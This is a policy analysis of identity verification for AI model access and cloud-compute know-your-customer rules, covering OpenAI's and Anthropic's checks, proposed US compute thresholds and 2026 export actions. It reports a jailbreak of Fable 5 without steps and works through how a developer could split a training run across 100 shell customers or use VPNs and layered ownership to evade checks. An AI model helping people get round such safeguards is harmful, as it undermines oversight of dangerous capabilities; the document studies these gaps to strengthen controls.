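Under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by August, both companies ask for a physical document, and neither would accept that researcher's d-you credential or any other digital ID. OpenAI mainly checks customers who want something extra, such as an advanced model or help with hacking tools, and those who fail keep the service they already had. Anthropic mainly checks accounts it has doubts about, and customers who fail may lose their account.

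### OpenAI's organisation verification

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the company wanted to reduce unsafe use. In Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, an analyst guessed that OpenAI had other motives too, including protecting its models from copying and being able to connect a harmful prompt to a real person.

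OpenAI's check has an identity part and a business part, and a customer may need one or both. For the identity part, the customer photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards and residence permits. For the business part, OpenAI may ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorised to do so. It may compare the answers with official registers and screen the organisation for risk.

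Passing OpenAI's identity check gives a customer access to the models or features that required it, although some also need a separate approval. Customers who fail keep the access they already had. Failing matters little to a hobbyist, but it could be serious for a start-up whose product needs the newest model. OpenAI's staff can't override the result, and the company doesn't explain individual decisions.

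An "organisation" can be a single freelancer, and some freelancers have complained on OpenAI's forum. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, one wrote that the software reported success but the settings page then showed a rejection, with no way to retry. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another developer described submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The software found a mismatch and locked the form, so the developer could not submit a passport with the name in English instead. Forum posts don't show how common such refusals are, but the second refusal looks easy to avoid because a passport chip stores the name in Latin letters.

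Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. In June the limit was one organisation per ID in 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. This limit is probably the part of the check that is most useful against copying, but it inconveniences consultants who manage several clients' accounts.

OpenAI can also ask any ChatGPT user for ID. Wallstreetcn described a screenshot from June in which ChatGPT asked for an ID document and a live video selfie that required the user to turn their head and blink. Wallstreetcn interpreted this as a sign that checks were spreading from flagged accounts to ordinary users, but one screenshot can't show how many people received the request.

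Since January, software has estimated the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as the account's age and when the user is active. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can send a selfie or an ID to Persona, the contractor that Anthropic also uses. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI doesn't see what the user sends and learns only what it needs to choose the right version of ChatGPT. An AI company can therefore already act on a single attribute, such as age, without holding the user's ID, provided that users trust the contractor.

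### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI program now called Daybreak, reduces refusals for approved security workers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for working attack code, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The same model with trusted access wrote the code but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, ran the attack and broke into a test server.

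OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The identity check therefore controls access to abilities that the public model already has but refuses to use. An impostor who gained approval would get past many of those refusals. However, OpenAI still blocks activities such as credential theft and attacks on other people's systems, even for approved users.

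By November OpenAI had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which it approves separately:

| Access | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| No approval | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; standard safeguards on the Astra model |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from Astra too; organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with a further approval | GPT-6 Cyber, for organisations connecting from internet addresses on an approved list |

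An individual who wants to join has to:

1. have an eligible paid plan
2. turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a physical security key
3. pass an identity check, which people under 18 always fail
4. wait for OpenAI to review the application

A security key is a small device that holds a private key and uses it to sign a message proving that the device is present. The private key can't leave the device, and the device won't sign for a fake website, which protects against phishing. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as a security key. OpenAI also checks signed information from the device to identify the model of security key.

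The requirement took effect on September 1, and existing individual members had until October 1 to comply, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Organisations apply separately, and OpenAI may ask about their security work and intended tasks. A contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive models. In May, organisations could skip Advanced Account Security if they confirmed that their own login system resisted phishing.

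This makes the login much stronger than the identity check. The security key meets the main requirements of AAL3, the top US level for logins. If OpenAI's identity check consists of one photographed document and a selfie, as in organisation verification, it reaches only IAL1, the lowest level for identity proofing. An impostor who passed the check would have a very well protected account. Using a digital wallet or a passport chip to check identity would fix this imbalance at little cost to people who have already bought a security key.

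Forrester also objected that keys cost money to buy, ship and replace, that people with limited vision or dexterity may struggle with them, and that they may not be on sale in some countries. It added that automated software can't touch a key each time it sends a request, and that if a person uses the key once and the software then works unattended, a thief might be able to take over the session. Forrester would prefer software passkeys tied to one device, and only for high-risk security work. That would be more convenient, but a dedicated key is probably worth the trouble when the account can be used to attack live systems.

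A member who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a suitable key registered can lose access. To return, they have to repeat the identity check and apply again. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the whole account permanently. OpenAI also removed individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding that a technical fault in its verification process had affected them. It told them to reapply but did not promise to approve them.

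### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists broad triggers: certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety or compliance measures. In June a spokesperson gave a narrower account, saying the requests went to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By November, EconoTimes reported, accessing Claude from an unsupported region or reselling it without authorisation could prompt a request.

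Anthropic's customer photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can view the images on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* covered only individuals and also let them use a computer's webcam. Virtual cameras are easy to install on computers, so requiring a phone may make it harder to submit forged video.

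Anthropic allows several attempts, which should help people who fail because of a blurry photo, and those who run out can contact the company. Anthropic may still ban people who pass. The reasons listed on the earlier page included creating the account from an unsupported location and being under 18, while the later page mentions only repeated violations of the company's policies or terms as an example.

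In October, users with Russian passports reported being banned immediately after uploading them, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. One of them published a letter from Anthropic's security team, which said that its automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not specify any violation.

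It isn't clear that nationality caused these bans. Anthropic's published policy restricts use by location and doesn't mention citizenship, and the company had not confirmed any link, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Many of the people asked to verify their identity may already have raised suspicion, for example by using a virtual private network. Some Chinese passport holders kept their accounts, while one reported being approved on October 31 and losing the account after a second review on November 12.

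Anthropic may treat a passport as evidence of location. The one clue is Meduza's report that the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. If so, a passport is a poor fit for the rule, because it shows citizenship and is weak evidence of where somebody lives. A digital ID from the country of residence could be better evidence, at least where the issuer recorded a home address. Estonia's e-Residency would not help, because its holders don't have to live in Estonia.

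### The refusal of digital IDs

Anthropic's help page excluded digital and mobile IDs in June, and the August 30 version still did. OpenAI's August 10 page excludes mobile driving licences and digital ID cards. Neither company gives a reason.

Both checks rely on a camera, which probably explains why they refuse photos of a screen. That refusal is sensible, because anyone can display a picture of a licence on a phone. But a digital ID wallet sends signed data instead of a photo, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

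The companies may have decided that support for digital IDs isn't worth building yet. They have customers all over the world, and even in the EU most countries have no digital ID wallet yet. Each connection to an ID system costs money, and the companies would still need the camera check for everyone else. These are good reasons not to require digital IDs but weaker reasons not to offer them as an option, especially for Daybreak, where a wrong approval could do serious harm.

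Both companies accept passports, and reading the passport's chip would work for customers in many countries without a new system in each one. But the companies' help pages ask only for a camera and don't mention reading the chip. If the companies don't read it, they are relying on the picture of the document, which was the weakest part of the check in the Maryland test, even though the chip holds signed data.

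### The November rules on ownership

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new policy, effective November 12, and described most of the changes as clarifications. People in unsupported regions, which include China and Russia, may not use Claude. Companies may not use it if they are incorporated or headquartered in such a region, or if people or organisations there control them or own a majority stake, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

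Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) presented this as a tightening of access for Russian-controlled organisations, including those that use Claude through cloud platforms. But the ownership rule dates from 2025, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, set the threshold at more than 50% direct or indirect ownership by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. One reason it gave was that such companies could distil Claude to improve their own models.

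Suppose a company in Shanghai owns all of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a software company in Singapore. The Singapore company is ineligible because a company in China indirectly owns more than half of it. If the Shanghai company owned only 60% of the holding company, its indirect share of the Singapore company would be 36%. It would still control both companies, so the rule on control would probably apply.

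Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't ask for a list of owners in its business check. To find out who owns a customer, it would have to look the owners up, ask for more documents or trust the customer's answer. Checking employees' nationality would not help, because a Russian citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company, for example, is eligible under the published rule.

### The November rules on resellers

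Since November 20, model routers, also called AI gateways, have needed OpenAI's review and approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). These services offer models from several developers through one account and pass their customers' requests on to the models. An app that uses a model for its own features, such as a travel site that summarises hotel reviews, doesn't need approval for that alone.

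Approved services have to apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) explained that coordinated enforcement means that if one service bans a user, the others must refuse that user too. This requires the services to recognise the same person. A digital ID could help, but many privacy-friendly systems deliberately give each service a different pseudonym for the same user, which would prevent two services from matching their ban lists.

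Huxiu expected the rule to be hardest on b.ai, a router founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. The router had attracted more than two million users with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu argued that b.ai would have to change a great deal or give up OpenAI's models. It also suggested that OpenAI had commercial motives, since some resellers use pools of cheap accounts to sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price. Huxiu cited an audit in which nearly 46% of tests failed to confirm that a reseller was supplying the model it advertised.

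Huxiu says OpenAI allows approved routers, rather than banning them all, because they reach customers OpenAI can't easily serve itself and can help it detect copying. Approval also gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible. But OpenAI then depends on another company to notice misuse, and that company loses revenue whenever it bans a customer.

Customers can get Daybreak through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, but they still need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also applies to people who use Claude through a cloud provider, an authorised reseller or another company's product. Much less is publicly known about which users must show ID before using models made by Google and other developers.

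### Checking everyone or only some users

An AI company could check every user, or only those who want risky capabilities. The best argument for checking everyone is the risk of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to copy it. They can ask ordinary questions from many ordinary accounts, so checking only users who want hacking tools wouldn't affect them. Desai's figure of about 670 exchanges per account also suggests that a per-account limit would have to be very low to catch this. Universal checks would also make it easier to keep out banned users and to find the person behind a harmful request that the company's filters missed.

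Checking every user would also affect many people who pose no danger. OpenAI had about 800 million users in April 2025, by its chief executive's estimate. If a check wrongly refused 3% of them, 24 million people would lose access or need help from staff. The same error rate among 10,000 applicants to a programme like Daybreak would affect 300 people, few enough for staff to review each case. Some users would leave rather than comply. Wallstreetcn quoted one commenter who suggested switching to models that run on people's own computers.

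Checking only users of risky capabilities costs less than checking everyone, and applicants have a reason to cooperate. OpenAI makes roughly this case for trusted access, which it expects to widen as identity checks and monitoring improve. This approach works only if the company knows in advance which capabilities are dangerous and its models reliably refuse to provide them to unverified users. The check only inconveniences honest people if an attacker can persuade the ordinary model to write the same attack code.

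A whole model may also seem too risky for general release. In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-cleared customers, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The restriction had ended by July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Clearing customers one by one may be practical for a short preview, but it would be very slow for a product that millions of people want. The June order to withdraw Fable 5 from foreign nationals restricted access by nationality instead.

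Anthropic's practice of checking flagged accounts falls between these approaches. Most users avoid the check, and the company can respond to behaviour that nobody predicted. But the check comes after some of the harm, and customers flagged by mistake bear the burden of proof. The reports from October suggest that some customers don't know what they have to prove.

A light check for everyone and a strict one for risky capabilities would fit the threats better than a single standard. A pseudonymous credential, limited to one per person, would be enough for the light check. The strict check needs a signed credential and evidence of permission to test. Both companies currently use much the same check, a photographed ID, for everything.

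### Published results

The companies have published very little about how well their checks work. EconoTimes reported that, by November 12, Anthropic had released no total for identity checks or account closures. OpenAI's help pages don't give rates of refusal or successful appeal, or the number of abusers the checks have caught. OpenAI also did not say how many people its Daybreak Blue fault affected.

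Anthropic's earlier page said that verification usually took less than five minutes. OpenAI says only that the Daybreak identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on its review. After OpenAI approves an organisation, changes to an API project's access can take about 15 minutes. A member who can no longer sign in and uses a recovery key has to wait 48 hours.

Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checks mostly stop impostors or inconvenience customers. The number of refusals wouldn't show this either, because it counts both impostors and real customers with worn cards. More informative figures would be how many refusals the companies reversed on appeal and how many accounts they later banned for serious misuse after the holder had passed the check.

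## Identity checks for renting cloud compute

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that few customers can afford it. A cloud provider can therefore spend days investigating each of these customers, which OpenAI couldn't do for every ChatGPT user. But these customers are companies, and an ID document doesn't show who owns or controls a company.

The United States has been trying since 2021 to write rules for identity checks on customers who rent cloud compute. The newest rules took effect on November 19, 2026, and are aimed at overseas data centres that rent chips to companies from China and similar countries.

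### Egan and Heim's proposal

In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers whose projects would use at least as much compute as training a frontier model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have crossed that threshold at the time. A provider could calculate how many operations a customer had used from its bills, because it charges by the chip-hour and knows how fast its chips are. It would keep a running total for each customer and start the check before the customer reached the threshold.

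The check would cover:

- The company: its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members.
- The people behind it: the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and official ID number of key staff and every beneficial owner. A beneficial owner here is anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it.
- The purpose: a broad description of what the compute is for and, where relevant, details of anyone the customer will sublet it to.
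- Later use: whether the customer's usage still fits the stated purpose.

The provider would keep a record of the customers it served or refused, and report to the government only those that matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs could include unclear funding, board members with significant ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than frontier models typically need. Another would be appearing on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

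Egan and Heim thought controls on chip sales were too blunt to use alone. A few chips in China would not worry the US government, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster that it can't see. A cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses, so it can allow small projects and refuse large ones. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers because those customers would then turn to other suppliers or to China's own chips. They wanted to bar organisations on the Entity List from compute above the threshold, and to use the checks to learn whether further restrictions were needed.

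They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They expected training compute to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would make it 8 to 64 times as large after three years. A threshold that stayed at GPT-4's level would gradually cover developers far behind the frontier. But training methods also become more efficient, so a dangerous model might later need less compute than it does now.

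A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies could monitor their own use and keep the same records. Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by describing its use as internal.

### What cloud providers already know

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to use the billing and hardware data they already hold to help verify who their customers are. In some cases, they also want providers to use this data to enforce rules, for example by refusing compute to a developer without a required licence.

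It is harder to verify what a customer is doing, because training a model and running a finished one for millions of users both take many chips. According to Egan and Heim, the way the chips are networked can help distinguish the two uses. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so the customer needs fast links between them, while copies of a finished model can work mostly on their own. The provider knows about these links because the customer has to order them.

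Some cloud providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. The provider can still count the chip-hours the customer uses. Heim and colleagues hope that with more research the same technology could let customers prove facts about a training run, such as which safety tests they ran, without revealing anything else.

### Splitting a training run among 100 customers

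Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That rate is roughly the training speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

- Work for one chip: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds
- Time available: 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- Chips needed: 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6), or about 32,000

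That is about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Spending $10,000 to investigate this customer would use less than 0.01% of that amount.

If the developer sets up 100 customers and splits the work evenly, each one rents about 320 chips, pays $1.4 million and performs 10^24 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so each customer would be far below Egan and Heim's threshold. An order for 320 chips could also plausibly come from an ordinary start-up.

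Egan and Heim expected people to try this, just as some bank customers break up a large cash deposit to avoid a report. They would make providers responsible for noticing when several apparent customers are really one, and would have providers share information with each other.

Splitting the work also makes training harder, because the 100 groups of chips have to exchange data to train a single model. If they are all with one provider, it may notice heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. If the developer spreads them over several providers, none of them sees the whole pattern, but the links between data centres are slower. Slow links may become less of an obstacle, because researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication. The developer would also need 100 convincing companies with different owners.

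Small jobs are harder to screen. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model might rent eight chips for five hours to run it, which is 40 chip-hours and costs about $80. The 69 million chip-hours in the example would cover 1.7 million rentals of this size, too many customers to investigate at $10,000 each. The attack also looks like any other small job unless the provider inspects the customer's data.

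Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme covers developing models but not inference, the running of finished ones. It also misses small specialised models, some of which had already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They thought other safeguards would suit these models better. The scheme would only partly suit large-scale inference, which has few customers but whose purpose is hard to verify.

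A personal digital ID would be easiest to use for small rentals of cloud compute, because the customer is often an individual. A provider could check these customers automatically and very cheaply. The checks would discourage some attackers and give the police a name after an attack, but the provider would learn almost nothing about what a customer planned to do.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

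In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump signed an order aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 added a duty to report large training runs by foreigners. In January 2024 the department put both into one proposed rule, which had four main parts:

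1. Customer identification programme: each US provider of rented computing infrastructure would need a written procedure for finding out which customers were foreign and verifying their identity. It would collect details such as the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses.
2. Foreign resellers: the provider would have to make sure that foreign businesses reselling its services ran the same checks, and stop dealing with those that didn't.
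3. Reports on training runs: the provider would have to tell the department, within 15 days, about a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.
4. Special measures: the department could ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers, or for a whole country that attackers used heavily.

This was almost the reverse of Egan and Heim's scheme. The identity checks were for foreign customers and had no compute threshold, so they would have covered a Kenyan student renting a small server for a website but not an American company training a frontier model. Americans would still have had to answer questions, since a provider can't exempt them until it knows who they are. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers whose use reached frontier scale.

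Only the reporting requirement depended on the size of the model. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, the size of the run in the example, and the proposed rule left the department to define the final threshold.

The proposal seems to have died without taking effect. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. He left his own 2021 order in place, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule under it. A bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, also suggests that the proposal never took effect. It would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors would have had much less reason to propose this if providers already had to report.

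### The Remote Access Security Act

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that those controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This is why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not legally buy.

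The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. This would increase its access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. By the arithmetic of the example, that many chips would be enough for about 21 training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled technology. The Act does not prescribe an identity check. According to the law firm Freshfields, BIS would have to write further regulations and could choose to control many items or only certain items, users and purposes. Almost any version of those regulations would lead to some kind of identity check, because a provider can't tell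 whether it needs a licence for a customer without knowing who the customer is.

The House and Senate texts differ on which cloud services they cover. The US government distinguishes three kinds:

| Service | What the customer does | Senate text | IAPS's recommendation | House text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Rents machines and installs their own software | Covered | Covered | Covered |
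| Platform | Runs their own code or trains a model on a system the provider manages | Not covered | Covered | Appears to be covered |
| Software | Uses a finished program, such as a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Appears to be covered |

IAPS considers the Senate text too narrow because a company could avoid the law by training its model on a managed platform, which uses the same chips, instead of renting bare machines. The House text closes this gap. It covers access through any network connection, including the internet, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. IAPS worries that such a broad definition could give the government sweeping power over ordinary software services.

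The House text could also let BIS control who may use American AI models, including by nationality. IAPS doesn't think this is a reason to exclude software altogether. The government has already tried to restrict models under other powers poorly suited to the task, and Congress could use the Act to specify what BIS may and may not do.

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower in other ways too. It applies to governments and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to people under those governments' jurisdiction. The Secretary of Commerce must also find that the use poses a serious risk, for example by training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons. The authority would end after ten years. Within the first year, the department would have to report on how to protect privacy and limit compliance costs for licence applicants.

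The Senate text covers only people who connect from outside the United States. It would not cover an employee of a Chinese company who worked from Seattle, and an employee in Shanghai could use a virtual private network to appear to be in Seattle.

The Act is not yet law. According to Freshfields, a previous version stalled in the Senate. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that by mid-November the current bill had passed only the House, and that senators were also working on other proposals, such as letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027. If the Senate passed a different version, the House would have to agree to the changes.

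### The November 2026 rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile targeted rented compute by controlling chip exports. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of compute to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Both chip exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including whether people in these countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

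A data centre that starts serving such customers after the chips are sold also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served them have 90 days from November 19 to obtain one. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

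The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The training run in the example would take more than ten years on that many chips. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind.

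Egan and Heim's threshold counts operations over time, while this one counts the computing capacity supplied to the customer. Capacity is easier to check because it is usually in the contract. But the limit does not depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. A customer with 700 chips would stay below it indefinitely, yet would perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in two years, close to the estimate for training GPT-4.

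Splitting could also get around this threshold, since 320 chips is less than half of it. The rule adds up compute across data centres that are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by spreading a project over several sites. Morrison Foerster considers how compute is added up one of the main issues for companies to raise before public comments close on January 19, 2027.

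The rule controls exports, so it is aimed at data centres abroad. When a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody exports them, so the Remote Access Security Act would still matter for cloud providers inside the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on the cloud but not abandoned it.

Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, an exporter seeking a licence to sell chips to China has to show that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to them. The US government therefore depends on the Chinese buyer to check its own customers and turn away those who aren't authorised.

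### What a personal digital ID adds when the customer is a company

Suppose a software company in Tallinn wants to rent 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Finland. Its director signs the contract with her Estonian electronic ID. This gives the data centre good evidence that she exists and that her ID was used to sign. The data centre can check the Estonian company register to confirm that she is a director.

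Under the November rule, though, the data centre needs to know whether the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The director's credential doesn't show this. The rule would cause a problem for an Estonian running a Chinese company's subsidiary, but not for a Chinese citizen running an Estonian company. BIS applied the same headquarters test to chip sales before extending it to rented compute. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, but owners can conceal their ownership through other companies or people.

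A digital ID still helps to verify the people behind a corporate customer. Egan and Heim's list includes personal details of every beneficial owner and of key staff, and a digital ID wallet could supply many of these details, signed by the issuer. This would make it difficult to invent a director or impersonate an employee of a respectable company. The checks would also cost little, because even a very large customer has only a few such people. Anyone without a digital ID could use the chip in their passport.

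It could also help uncover a split training run. If the same person signed for 20 of the 100 customers in the example, a provider that received a stable identifier from the credential would notice. The provider would not notice if the developer found 100 different people to sign, or used several providers that each saw a different pseudonym.

Personal details matter more under the Senate text of the Remote Access Security Act because it also covers individuals under the jurisdiction of the four governments. The text doesn't specify whether this means citizens, residents or both. BIS would have to decide that before providers knew which details they needed from a digital ID.

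### Cost, confidentiality and competitiveness

Critics of bank KYC often complain about its cost, and cloud providers could face the same burden. Egan and Heim reply that the checks would affect only a small number of customers at a few large, rich providers. These customers also have most of the information ready, because their banks have already asked for it.

The reply depends on a high threshold, so it would not have applied to the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer of rented infrastructure. The November rule is more like Egan and Heim's scheme than it first appears, because renting 760 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million, enough to pay for a serious investigation. But some of the work must now be done by data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia, who may know much less about American export law than Microsoft or Amazon do.

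AI developers want to keep their valuable data and methods confidential. Egan and Heim argue that providers can carry out KYC without seeing either, by using identity documents, chip-hours and order details. Their argument is convincing for establishing who the customer is and how much compute they use, but less so for confirming the purpose, which a customer can lie about.

To catch a training run split across several cloud providers, the providers would have to compare customers. Some of them, such as Google, also develop AI models, and a list of who is renting how many chips would be very useful to a competitor. Egan and Heim want providers to share information in ways that preserve privacy, and the government to explain what antitrust law allows. A government office could compare the lists instead, but it would then hold a record of nearly every large AI project in the country.

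The third objection is that American companies would lose business. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) says the Act could significantly disrupt cloud providers' compliance, which they have based for nearly 20 years on the understanding that computing power is not an export. Heim and colleagues add that closer oversight could make it harder to sell to foreign governments. They think other countries would need to adopt the scheme too, or developers would move to places with looser rules.

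The November rule partly addresses this, because moving to a foreign provider doesn't help a customer if the provider uses chips that the United States controls. BIS also says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Customers could still use chips that the United States doesn't control, and stricter rules give China more reason to build them. This is why Egan and Heim wanted to collect information first and restrict only the riskiest customers. BIS has instead chosen to require licences straight away, so the effect on American business will depend heavily on how many it grants.

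## The June 2026 order to restrict two models by nationality

In June 2026, five months before the November rule on rented chips, the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. Its order restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The nationality credential that Desai proposes might have kept them running, depending on what exactly the order required.

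### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

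Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary about it on June 11. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

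The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In one case, Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an attack on a software flaw, and every weaker model Anthropic tested could do the same.

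On June 26, a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter on June 30 ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

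Anthropic described a solution that did not involve identity checks. It trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests to the main model) that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

### Was using the model an export?

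Lutnick's letter required a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

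- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A BIS regulation allows the bureau to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

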